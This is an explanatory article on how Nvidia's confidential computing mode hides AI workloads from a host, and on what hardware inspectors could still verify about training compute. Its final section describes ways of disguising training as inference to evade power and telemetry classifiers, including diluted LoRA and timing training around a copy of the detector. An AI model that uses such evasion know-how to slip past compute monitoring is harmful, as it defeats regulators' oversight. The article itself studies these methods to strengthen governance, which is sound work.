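# Confidential GPU computing and the inspection of AI workloads

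## What do confidential computing and workload inspection protect, and from whom?

Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that keep a program and its data secret from whoever controls the computer it runs on. Processor makers first built it for ordinary servers. Nvidia extended it to AI chips with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell chips also have it. An AI developer can rent one of these chips from a cloud company, and the company's staff should be unable to read what the chip is computing.

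Workload inspection is an idea from AI governance. Some proposals would use a device to check each job sent to an AI chip against rules that governments or other parties have agreed on, and to block jobs that break them. One such rule might cap the computation used to train a single model. Enforcing it requires some knowledge of what the chip is doing, which confidential computing is designed to hide from everything between the customer and the chip.

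### The machine and its parts

An AI accelerator is a chip that does huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. An accelerator cannot run on its own. It sits in a server, called the host, which has an ordinary processor, memory, an operating system and usually a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. The host also includes the administrators who run it. Work reaches the accelerator over the host link, which in most servers is a PCI Express (PCIe) connection. The customer is the party whose code, data or model runs on the accelerator. Customers often rent accelerators, but a company with its own data centre is its own customer, which matters a good deal for governance.

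The customer's software operates the accelerator through a program called a driver. The driver writes a list of instructions, called the command buffer, such as copying a block of data to an address and then running a kernel on it. A kernel here is a program that runs on the accelerator, not the kernel of an operating system, and it is often as small as one matrix multiplication. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a minimal program that imitates a model producing text. Each step of generation launched about 181 kernels, with five matrix multiplications in each of 36 layers and one more to score the possible next words. Even someone with full access to the command buffer would therefore see a long stream of near-identical small jobs and have to work out what they add up to.

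Bulk data moves by direct memory access, in which a device reads or writes memory by itself while the processor does other work. This is fast, but a device with unrestricted access to memory can copy everything in it.

On an unprotected server, secrecy depends on the operator's good behaviour. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, point out that the prompts, the generated text and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are in plaintext in host memory and on the interconnect. The hypervisor, the host's operating system, another tenant with enough privileges or a person with physical access can read them.

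### When the host is the adversary

Confidential computing takes the host off that list, starting with the CPU. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold. Devices lose direct access to the virtual machine's private memory, so software inside the virtual machine encrypts outgoing data and puts it in a staging buffer, which is shared, unprotected memory that the device can read (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*).

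A disk or network card can handle ciphertext without decrypting it. An accelerator has to compute on what it receives, so, as Gu and colleagues note, code and data must be in plaintext in its memory while it works. Nvidia therefore extended protection to the accelerator itself. In confidential mode, the chip and the driver encrypt and authenticate what passes between them. Data is in plaintext inside the confidential virtual machine and the accelerator's package, and encrypted on the route between them.

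The trust boundary contains every component that can see the customer's plaintext. The customer has to trust all of them, because any one could leak it. The design in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) relies on Intel's and Nvidia's hardware to encrypt, isolate and report accurately, on an Intel service that checks the reports from Intel's processors, and on standard cryptography. The customer does not have to trust the infrastructure provider, the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the network, and so trusts two chip makers instead of a cloud company. The customer's own software is also inside the boundary. An attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine also defeats the accelerator's protection, and Gu and colleagues cite many flaws that researchers have found in both AMD's and Intel's versions of these machines.

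A remote customer can use attestation to check that confidential computing is switched on. An attestation is a signed statement by the hardware of what it is and which firmware or software it has loaded. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on auditing AI models, explains the steps. The manufacturer burns a unique secret into each chip. As the machine starts, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each layer of software it loads. It puts the hashes in a report and signs the report with a key that traces back to the burned-in secret. The customer compares the hashes with the expected ones and sends anything sensitive only if they match. The report proves nothing if the secrets leak from the chip or the manufacturer mishandles the keys that certify them.

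Attestation is the part of confidential computing that governance people like best, because people other than the customer can do the check. In *Double Blind Evals*, each participant verifies the attestation report independently, and a regulator could do the same.

In the threat model that Gu and colleagues set out, the adversary may control the host's boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and attached devices. It may also record and alter traffic on the host link, load different firmware onto the GPU, or remove the GPU from its slot and put it back. Confidential mode should still preserve secrecy and detect interference. The model does not cover availability, so the host can stop the work at any moment. It also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the wiring inside.

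Excluding availability and physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud customer, but the exclusions have different implications for governance. Because availability is not guaranteed, an inspector's gate can refuse to pass a job without breaking any guarantee, and the host could already block the job itself. The exclusion of physical attacks is a problem for a government that wants to check a rival's data centre, because the rival owns the chips, has laboratories, and can take as long as it likes.

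### When the customer is the adversary

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes the governance problem using two roles. A Prover operates a computing cluster and wants to show that no undeclared workloads ran on it. A Verifier audits that claim and must make sure the Prover could not have doctored the evidence. The rules the Verifier applies come from a rule-setter, which may be one body or several.

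In a rented cloud, the Prover may be the host, and the customer is a separate party whose secrets the host must also respect. When an AI developer owns the data centre, it is both customer and host. Confidential mode is still useful there because it can keep rogue employees and intruders away from the model. But it also keeps out the inspector, and the secrecy now benefits the party under inspection.

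Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part series on hardware for AI governance, distinguish three situations in which someone might try to get around the rules. Next to the cloud case they look like this:

| Setting | Likely adversary | Means of attack | What protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential cloud computing | The host | Control of the server's software, the host link and the GPU's firmware | The customer's work stays secret and unaltered |
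| Domestic oversight | An AI developer, in secret | Firmware flaws that allow plausible deniability; tampering with a few chips that it can report as lost | The regulator can detect cheating |
| Treaty verification | A state, in secret | Perhaps hundreds of specialists; weaknesses planted while the device is still in design | Other states can detect cheating |
| Treaty enforcement | A state, possibly in the open | Perhaps thousands of experts; attacks that scale to a whole fleet of chips | The rules hold even after the state has walked out |

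The precedent given for the domestic case is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests. A company that cheats this way has to limit how many people know, because of whistleblowers. A state has less reason to worry about them, and it may even have helped design the inspection hardware.

The hardware has to withstand much more if the adversary doesn't need to stay hidden. If the adversary does need to stay hidden, seals that show tampering are enough, provided someone inspects them occasionally. An adversary who no longer cares about being detected will cut the inspection device out, and the only defence is a chip that stops working before they succeed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues for aiming at tamper evidence, the kind of assurance that international nuclear inspectors provide, rather than holding out for hardware that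 nobody can defeat. That seems right for verification, but it doesn't cover the last row of the table.

Petrie and Aarne observe that stealing sensitive data might take a single compromised device, while dodging a licensing rule might take thousands or millions. Inspection can therefore tolerate some compromised devices in a way that confidentiality can't, at least when the secret is a set of model weights and one copy is enough. So an inspection device that can read its customers' plaintext has to meet the stricter security standard that confidentiality requires, even if enforcing its rules would require less.

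### A gate in front of the chip

The best-developed proposal for such a device is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had the original idea, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed it into a design in *Interim Report*, with Dalrymple and Nora Ammann as co-authors. The same four restated the case in a longer series the next year. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) starts from a familiar difficulty in arms control. States may be willing to limit AI development if their rivals do too, but proving compliance usually means revealing secrets to foreigners. A trusted third party could inspect the secrets and report only the result. The hardware is meant to fill that role, because no third party is acceptable to all the major powers.

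It has two main parts. The first is a guarantee processor, an auditable and ideally open-source chip that sits between the accelerator and everything outside it, with access to all the information and instructions going in and out. The second is a tamper-resistant enclosure around both chips. If sensors in the enclosure detect a breach, they trigger a wipe of the secret keys and, optionally, blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the accelerator. The guarantee processor's firmware contains the rules, and changing them would require signatures from an agreed set of parties.

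Guarantee processors could verify or enforce a limit on the computation used to train a model. Training a large model involves many accelerators passing intermediate results to one another. Each guarantee processor counts the operations behind the result that its own accelerator produces, and attaches the count as a signed receipt. The next processor checks the receipt and adds its own count, so the final total covers all the computation behind the finished model. The processors can then produce a statement that the model took fewer than some number of operations, which reveals nothing else to outsiders about the architecture or the data. If the rule is a hard cap, a guarantee processor can block its accelerator from combining results whose total would exceed it.

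In Dalrymple's first version, devices would have enforced the whole rulebook automatically, with no need to report anything to anyone. By 2025 the four authors had backed away from that, partly because a chip cannot measure malicious intent and partly because many safety properties still lack definitions precise enough to check automatically. They now treat devices that only verify, and never block, as a serious alternative.

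An inspection device that blocks traffic must sit on the main data path. Petrie and Aarne call this component an "interlock", and in their strongest version it is the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator. The interlock can then treat the accelerator as a black box, so the rule-setter need not understand or trust the inside of a proprietary Nvidia chip. However, the closer the interlock sits to the chip, the more data it must handle. An H100 exchanges roughly 3 terabytes per second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring accelerators over Nvidia's NVLink, and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne also suggest a version that outsiders could retrofit by replacing the server's network card. It would be well placed to follow traffic between servers, but it would miss commands from a driver in the same server, which travel over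 the host link.

None of this is close to a product. Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment by 2027, in time for this decade's big data-centre construction. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the guarantee processor among mechanisms that need research and development, described it as a single point of failure, and found no published work on how much routing all of a chip's traffic through it would reduce performance.

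An admission processor is any hardware in front of the accelerator that determines whether submitted work may run. FlexHEG is one such design. Inspector is a broader term for whatever applies the rules, whether hardware or software, wherever it sits. The inspector's output is called the verdict, which at its simplest is "admit" or "refuse".

### Ciphertext outside, plaintext inside

In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues call flexHEG "an improved and extended form of confidential computing", and a year later Petrie and colleagues imagined early versions that would combine existing confidential computing features with a custom network card. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise treats Nvidia's confidential mode and flexHEG as two technical strategies for closing the trust boundary around the GPU. The definitions of confidential computing and workload inspection do not conflict. Both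 call for a sealed place where the work runs and for signed statements from which outsiders can learn something about the work without having access to it.

Whether a processor placed in front of an accelerator can read the workload depends on where the encryption ends. In the flexHEG design, it ends at the guarantee processor, which encrypts what leaves the enclosure and can read what passes between itself and the accelerator. In an H100 in confidential mode, it ends inside the accelerator. An admission processor placed in front of that chip receives ciphertext it can't read, because the driver and the chip hold the keys.

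Petrie and Aarne suggest in a footnote that a plug-in guarantee processor might read the accelerator's memory by direct memory access, but the current form of confidential computing blocks such access by third-party devices and might have to change. The 2024 report also lists as an open question how confidential computing and flexHEG should share the encryption hardware.

An admission processor outside the customer's trust boundary receives ciphertext, so it cannot apply any rule that depends on reading the content. A processor inside the boundary can apply such a rule, but the customer then has to trust it, and whoever writes its firmware, with access to the customer's code, data and weights. The processor could be built to output only a verdict, which is the aim of the flexHEG proposal, but it would still be inside the boundary because membership depends on what a component can read, regardless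 of what it does with the information.

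## How does an H100 in confidential mode hide commands and data from the host?

The driver and an H100 agree on secret encryption keys each time the chip starts in confidential mode. The host carries all the encrypted traffic between them but doesn't have the keys, and a firewall in the chip stops the host from reading the memory where the decrypted commands and data end up.

Nvidia has published the outline of this design but few of the details. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains it to customers. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a joint talk by Nvidia and Microsoft, gives the order of steps. Most of the rest comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, who partly reverse-engineered the system.

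They used a server with eight H100s and AMD processors, and assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine they controlled. Nvidia publishes the source code for the part of its driver that runs inside the operating system, so they added logging to that code to record what it sent to each part of the chip. The part that runs alongside the customer's application is closed-source, but it encrypts data using the open-source library OpenSSL, so they substituted a modified version that recorded the calls. They then compared these records with Nvidia's patents to work out what the chip was doing. This method is good at showing what the driver encrypts and with which key, but weaker at showing what happens next, because none of the logging reaches inside the chip.

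### Starting the chip with signed firmware

An H100's compute engines do the multiplications and hold no keys. Other engines on the chip handle security. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks firmware as the chip starts. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the chip's resources and negotiates the keys. The Secure Processor (SEC2) checks signed commands, decrypts some incoming data and wipes memory. Copy engines move data in and out of the chip and have built-in hardware to encrypt and decrypt it.

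To turn on confidential mode, the host's software or the management controller on the server's motherboard writes the setting to a memory chip on the GPU card and then resets the GPU. A dishonest host could leave the mode off and tell the customer it was on, but the attestation report records which of three modes the GPU is in: off, on, or a developer mode that leaves performance counters running.

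Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that after the reset, the GPU's firmware wipes the memory, the registers and any keys from the previous session. It then sets up the firewall before opening the PCIe connection, so the host never has an unprotected connection to the GPU.

These protections depend on genuine firmware, so each stage of the boot checks a digital signature on the next stage before running it. Permanent code in the chip checks the firmware for FSP, which starts first, and on some boards a separate security controller outside the GPU checks it too. FSP then checks the firmware for GSP, and GSP starts SEC2. Gu and colleagues took this order from an Nvidia engineer's post on the company's forum, and couldn't observe the last handover because it happens inside the chip.

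Nvidia ships the GSP firmware with the driver, which places it in unprotected memory where the host could alter it. The driver sends FSP the address, hash and signature of a small first image. FSP copies that image into the chip, verifies the signature and runs it. The small image then copies in the main image and verifies that as well. The host can prevent the GPU from starting by corrupting the firmware in memory, but it can't make the GPU run substitute firmware without Nvidia's signing key.

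### Agreeing on keys while the host listens

The driver and the GPU now need a shared secret, but the host can record the only connection between them. They use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol that lets devices identify themselves and open secure sessions. The driver starts the session and GSP responds. They carry out a Diffie–Hellman key exchange within the session, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

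In the textbook version of Diffie–Hellman, the driver and the GPU publicly agree on a prime number p and a base g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The GPU picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, modulo p, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p.

With p = 23 and g = 5, suppose the driver picks 6 and the GPU picks 15. The driver sends 8 and the GPU sends 19. The driver works out 19⁶ mod 23 and the GPU works out 8¹⁵ mod 23, and both get 2. The host has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. With numbers this small it could find the secrets by trying every possibility, but real exchanges use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find them.

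So a host that only listens learns nothing useful. But a host could also sit between the driver and the GPU, run a separate exchange with each while impersonating the other, and read everything it relays. An admission processor on the host link would be in a position to try the same attack. To prevent this, the driver uses the GPU's certificates to check that the other end is a real Nvidia GPU.

The driver and the GPU derive all the session keys from the shared secret, and the keys don't outlive the session. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud say the GPU allows the driver to load only once per boot. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU locks until its next reset, which destroys the keys and wipes the memory. A host that has recorded the encrypted traffic therefore can't get the keys from the GPU later.

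### Attestation up to Nvidia's root certificate

Nvidia burns a secret called the device identity key into each GPU. When the GPU starts, it mixes this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports.

A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to Nvidia. In a certificate, the holder of one key vouches for another key by signing it. The device identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key. One of Nvidia's provisioning keys signs the certificate for the device identity key, and two further certificates lead from there to Nvidia's root certificate, which signs itself. The verifier, usually a program in the customer's virtual machine, gets two of these certificates from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could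 supply a fake root and a fake chain leading to it. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

If the chain is sound, the verifier asks for the attestation report, which contains 64 records, each with a hash of some part of the GPU's firmware or configuration. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the records cover the fuses that control debugging, the firmware on the card, the firmware that came with the driver, the state of the PCIe firewall, and whether the chip is running in production or development mode. The verifier compares the records with a file of expected values downloaded from Nvidia. If they all match, the customer can switch the GPU to "ready", and it won't run the customer's programs until then.

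The comparison can fail even when nobody has tampered with the chip. Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by blowing fuses, after which they work normally. But the repair changed the GPU's measurements, and older drivers didn't recognise the new values, so attestation failed and Nvidia had to issue an advisory. A hash shows that something has changed, but only Nvidia's file of expected values shows whether the change is acceptable. Nvidia therefore decides which chips and firmware pass.

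The measurements that Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list do not cover the customer's kernels, data or model. A regulator can use the GPU's report to check that a chip is a genuine H100 in confidential mode, but not to find out what the chip is being used for.

### The firewall around GPU memory

Most of the GPU's memory belongs to what Nvidia calls the compute protected region. The PCIe firewall stops the host from reading or writing any of it. A similar firewall on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, keeps other GPUs out. The compute engines can work on plaintext at full speed inside the region, but any attempt to read or write outside it causes a memory fault, so even a malicious kernel can't simply copy the model's weights to memory that the host can read. Only the copy engines may move customer data into or out of the region, and they encrypt whatever they take out.

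The GPU's memory chips hold data unencrypted. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on stealing models from GPU memory, explains that kernels need the weights on every pass through the model, so encrypting the memory would slow every access prohibitively. The firewall controls who can request the data, but it would not stop someone who could read the chips directly. The chips sit inside the GPU's package, and Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers who open the package.

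Besides memory, a GPU has control registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and report its status. On an ordinary H100, the host can read many of them through a 16-megabyte window of addresses called BAR0. In confidential mode, the BAR0 decoupler hides most of this window. Gu and colleagues tested it with a program that scanned the whole window in about 4.2 million four-byte reads, first with confidential mode off and then on.

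| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues say the decoupler hides 99.78% of control registers. That figure overstates the decoupler's effect, because about 92% of the fields returned an error or a zero even with confidential mode off. The number of fields that returned an actual value is a better measure. It fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042 with confidential mode on, which is still a reduction of more than 99%.

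The host needs some registers to manage the card, for instance to reset it, so it isn't surprising that some remain. But Nvidia doesn't publish what the remaining 1,042 fields contain, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain them. Their scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host could still write to.

Nvidia also disables the performance counters, which could otherwise reveal what a kernel is doing, and the debugging port. The motherboard's management controller can still read the card's health data but can't get information about the customer's work.

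### Encryption that also detects tampering

The host can read and change everything that passes through the staging buffer, so the H100 protects this data using AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. AES is a standard cipher that turns a 16-byte block into another block that looks random to anyone without the key. GCM is a way of using AES to encrypt messages of any length and detect changes to them. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) specified GCM for the US standards agency NIST.

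GCM uses AES to generate a stream of random-looking bits, called a keystream, and combines it with the message using XOR. XOR flips a message bit where the keystream has a 1 and leaves it alone where the keystream has a 0. If the message is 1011 and the keystream is 0110, the ciphertext is 1101. The receiver has the same key, generates the same keystream and XORs it with the ciphertext, which flips the same bits back to give 1011.

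The keystream must be different for every message. GCM therefore feeds AES a 96-bit number called the initialization vector, or IV, along with the number of each block in the message. For message block Pᵢ, the ciphertext block is

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(key, IV, i)

where ⊕ stands for XOR. If the driver ever used the same key and IV for two messages, the host could XOR the two ciphertexts and the keystream would cancel out, leaving the XOR of the two plaintexts. Anyone who knew one message could then work out the other. NIST (2023) says that GCM's security depends strongly on never repeating an IV.

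In the H100, the IV is a message counter. The driver and the GPU each keep a copy and increase it after every message. Each channel (a separate stream of work to the GPU) has one counter for each direction. Channels that use the same copy engine share its keys, so their IVs must also differ from each other.

Encryption alone wouldn't stop the host from changing a message. If the host flips a bit of the ciphertext, the same bit flips in the plaintext. A host that knew where an address sat in a command could alter the address without reading it. So the sender also computes a tag, a short code that depends on the key, the IV and the whole ciphertext. The receiver computes its own tag and compares the two. If one bit has changed, the tags won't match, and the receiver rejects the message.

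The counter and the tag together also prevent replay, in which the host saves a valid message and sends it again. Suppose the host records message 57 and resends it when message 58 is due. The GPU takes the IV from its own counter, which is now at 58, rather than from the sender, so the tag doesn't match and the GPU rejects the message.

GCM's tag can also cover data that the sender leaves in plaintext, so the host can read that data but can't change it undetected. The H100's driver leaves some commands unencrypted but attaches an HMAC, a code computed with a secret key, which SEC2 checks before executing them.

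### The 44 session keys

Gu and colleagues found that the driver and GPU use 44 different keys, which the researchers list by engine and purpose. There are so many partly because the driver has two halves, one inside the operating system and one that runs with the customer's application. Both can send work to the GPU, and each has its own keys.

| Engine | Traffic | Keys | Who decrypts or checks it |
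|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | Management commands and replies | 2 | GSP decrypts commands, the driver decrypts replies |
| GSP | Memory transfers between driver and GSP | 2 | GSP decrypts what comes in, the driver decrypts what goes out |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults | 2 | The driver decrypts them |
| SEC2 | Setting up secure channels and submitting work | 4 | SEC2 checks signatures with two keys and decrypts data with two |
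| SEC2 | Commands to wipe memory | 2 | SEC2 checks signatures with one key; the other is unused so far |
| Copy engines | Bulk data, kernels and command buffers | 32 | Copy engines decrypt what comes in, the driver decrypts what goes out |
| Total | | 44 | |

An H100 in confidential mode has 44 keys. GSP and SEC2 have six each. The other 32 are for the eight logical copy engines, which have four each, one for each combination of direction and driver half (8 × 2 × 2 = 32).

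The number of keys depends on the driver version. Nvidia added the two keys for wiping memory fairly recently, and before that the driver signed memory-wiping commands with one of SEC2's other keys. Unusually, SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, and there are no keys for messages from SEC2 back to the driver. Gu and colleagues don't know why Nvidia built it that way.

The GPU has dedicated hardware for encryption, but the virtual machine has to do its share on the CPU, according to a reply in *UVM in confidential computing mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. This slows transfers but not the multiplications, which run on data that the GPU has already decrypted.

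### One kernel launch from start to finish

In ordinary mode, the host can see every command in a launch. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) demonstrated this on an ordinary GPU in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*. They found that the driver writes its commands into a command buffer, puts an 8-byte pointer to them in a queue, and then writes to a register called the doorbell, which signals the GPU to fetch the new work. The researchers modified Nvidia's open driver code to pause the CPU at every doorbell write, and copied out the complete list of commands each time. In confidential mode, the driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine, so the host can't modify it this way.

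Suppose a customer's model needs to multiply two matrices, A and B, on an H100 in confidential mode. The weights and the kernel's code are already in GPU memory. A copy engine read them from the staging buffer and decrypted them. The kernel launch then goes roughly as follows.

1. The customer's application asks CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, to run the multiplication. CUDA's half of the driver writes down the arguments, such as the addresses of A, B and the result. It also writes a launch record with the number of threads to use and the address of the kernel's code. All of this is plaintext in the virtual machine's private memory. The customer's software can read it and the host can't.

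2. The driver encrypts the arguments, the launch record and the commands, adds tags and copies the result to the staging buffer. The host can read the buffer, but it gets ciphertext, plus metadata such as size and timing.

3. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over the host link. A device plugged in between the server and the GPU sees what the host saw, and can't read it either.

4. An engine on the GPU checks the tags and decrypts the launch into the protected region. It is plaintext again, and only the GPU's own engines, running firmware signed by Nvidia, can read it.

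5. The GPU's command processor reads the launch record and assigns the work to the compute engines. They fetch the kernel's code, read A and B and write the result, all in plaintext and all inside the protected region. The host still can't read any of it.

6. The GPU puts an encrypted completion signal in the staging buffer, and the driver decrypts it. If the application wants the result back, a copy engine encrypts it with an outgoing key and sends it the same way. The host again gets ciphertext, and the customer's software can read the result once the driver has decrypted it.

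If the host alters the ciphertext in the staging buffer, the check in step 4 fails. The check also fails if the host substitutes ciphertext from an earlier launch, because the counter is wrong. The host can still delete or delay the message.

Gu and colleagues call their account of this path for CUDA "reasoned speculation". They saw CUDA's half of the driver collect its keys for SEC2 and for the copy engines, so it must use encryption of roughly this kind. They couldn't see how it uses those keys to launch a kernel, or which engine does the decryption in step 4.

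### How the GPU knows what to decrypt

A related path, unified virtual memory (UVM), is much easier to examine because its code is open. UVM lets the CPU and GPU share a single set of addresses and moves data between them as needed. Its driver constantly sends the GPU small jobs, such as updating the GPU's table of addresses, and in confidential mode these must also be encrypted in transit.

A GPU decrypts a message only when it receives a command to do so. If all commands arrive encrypted, it has no readable command to start the decryption. The driver cannot place that command directly in the protected region either, because the firewall blocks the write.

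The driver first sends SEC2 a fixed set of commands in plaintext, signed with an HMAC. The host can read the commands, but they contain no secrets, and it can't change them because SEC2 checks the signature. The commands set up 16 "work launch channels" on the copy engines, whose queues are inside the protected region.

Each of these channels then alternates between two batches of commands. The first batch never changes and only decrypts the second into protected memory. The driver writes a new second batch for each job. This batch decrypts the job's command buffer, builds a queue for it in protected memory and starts the job on a different copy engine. It then triggers a partner channel, which moves the work launch channel's queue forward by two places, returning it to the first batch. After the initial setup, the driver only has to leave encrypted jobs in the staging buffer.

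Gu and colleagues think CUDA may launch kernels through a similar arrangement, and it would be odd for Nvidia to have built two different ones. If they are right, an admission processor on the host link would find neither a kernel's commands nor a usable queue of pointers to them.

### When a job uses several H100s

Large models need more than one GPU, and the GPUs exchange data over NVLink. In 2023, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described a design in which GPUs would encrypt this traffic. Nvidia later released a mode for Hopper called Protected PCIe, which gives all eight GPUs in a server to a single confidential virtual machine. It encrypts the traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, not the traffic over NVLink. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia left NVLink traffic unencrypted for performance reasons.

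The host's software can't read NVLink traffic the way it reads the staging buffer, though someone who tapped the links or switches between the GPUs could see the intermediate results the GPUs exchange. *CloakLM* describes NVLink traffic as encrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell, but Nvidia's white paper says this only of Blackwell.

### What the closed code leaves unknown

Outsiders know least about the CUDA path, which matters most for AI workloads because it carries the customer's kernels, weights and data. Gu and colleagues rated six data paths between the virtual machine and the GPU for secrecy and protection against tampering, and entered a question mark under both for CUDA. The application half of the driver and the firmware on the GPU are closed-source.

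The remaining evidence is Nvidia's own description, and there is some reason not to take it too literally. In the company's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur write that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. Gu and colleagues found exceptions in the open parts of the driver, including the signed setup commands and the commands for wiping memory, which both cross in plaintext. These exceptions don't expose the customer's code or data, but they show that the actual design is less uniform than the white paper describes. Nobody outside Nvidia has been able to check whether CUDA has exceptions of its own.

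It is uncertain which engine inside the chip handles attestation and sets up confidential mode. The 2023 talk assigns both jobs to FSP, while Nvidia's patents assign them to SEC2. This makes little difference to a customer, since both engines are inside the trust boundary, but anyone who wanted to add an inspection step to the chip would need to know which firmware to change. In a thread on Nvidia's forum called *About CE and SEC2*, a user asked how the copy engines and SEC2 work together in confidential mode. The reply was that these are internal names and that Nvidia doesn't document them further.

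## What can an inspector learn or block without decrypting anything?

An inspector without the session keys can still read some of the driver's bookkeeping and measure the chip's power draw, running time and traffic. The inspector can use these signals to count chips and hours, and usually to tell whether a chip is training a model or just running one. The signals don't identify the program or the model, and an admission processor can't use them to refuse a single command.

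### Leaks in the driver's bookkeeping

Most of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found on the six data paths between the confidential virtual machine and the H100 concern chip management.

The driver sends management calls to GSP, the processor that controls the chip's resources, through queues in unprotected memory. The researchers logged these calls inside the virtual machine and labelled them using a list of 1,588 command types from Nvidia's development kit. They then dumped the same queues from the hypervisor to see what the host sees. The contents of each call were encrypted, but the headers and the pointers that show which entry comes next were in plaintext. The host can easily find the queues by scanning memory page by page for a table of their addresses, which begins with the table's own address.

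The researchers' dictionary lists 1,588 commands, but a host can't identify that many. It sees that a call happened and how many queue entries the call took up. For calls longer than one entry, this is often enough to guess the type.

Gu and colleagues also timed 4,394 memory transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) through GSP over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of it was the fixed overhead of the call. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that times the calls could tell large transfers from small ones.

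| Traffic | What the host can see | What the host might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Management calls to GSP | Headers and queue pointers | Track calls, and perhaps reorder, repeat or omit them |
| Memory transfers through GSP | How long each takes | Tell a large transfer from a small one |
| Reports of memory faults | A pointer that moves with each fault | Count faults |
| Unified virtual memory | Queue, pointers and completion signals of the setup channel | Redirect the queue, though SEC2 should reject unsigned commands |
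| Memory wiping | Signed commands and completion signals | See when the driver frees memory, or fake a completion signal |
| CUDA | Unknown | Unknown |

An inspector couldn't identify the running kernel or model from any of this metadata. The wiping commands are probably the most useful, since a burst of them suggests that a job has ended. But the customer's driver writes most of the metadata, and a customer with something to hide could modify the driver's open-source part to issue dummy calls.

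These leaks are also flaws that Nvidia may fix. Gu and colleagues reported them to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the headers and hiding the timing differences. A rule that relied on the leaks could stop working after a driver update, and it would give the regulator an interest in keeping a security hole open.

### Power draw as evidence of training

A chip draws power whether or not its traffic is encrypted, and training draws power in a distinctive pattern. When a model produces text, the chip runs data forward through the network. In training, it also runs a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then an optimizer update, which changes the weights. The update is limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic speed, so power dips briefly while it runs.

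For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a later Hopper chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing the classifier on each disguise after it had been trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises. The hardest to detect was diluted LoRA. LoRA updates only a small set of added weights, which uses less compute than full training, and diluting it means mixing the updates with a lot of real inference. The classifier caught 48–88% of these recordings, depending on the model, and at least 98% after the researchers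 added a rule for detecting the dip. The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69% compared with ordinary full training.

The chip's built-in sensors can provide similar evidence without a probe. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of them once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy. They also tested the classifier in five rounds of attack and defence. In the last round, the attacker knew how it worked. One attack ran a live copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy's output showed training as unlikely. After retraining on other attacks from that round, the classifier caught 43–87% of the ones it hadn't seen. But it caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, which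 is encouraging because training large models takes many GPUs.

Software normally reads the built-in sensors through the driver. In confidential mode, the driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine, so the inspector would be getting its evidence from the party it is inspecting. Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on tamper-resistant readings, which would need new hardware protections. An external probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to install and guard it.

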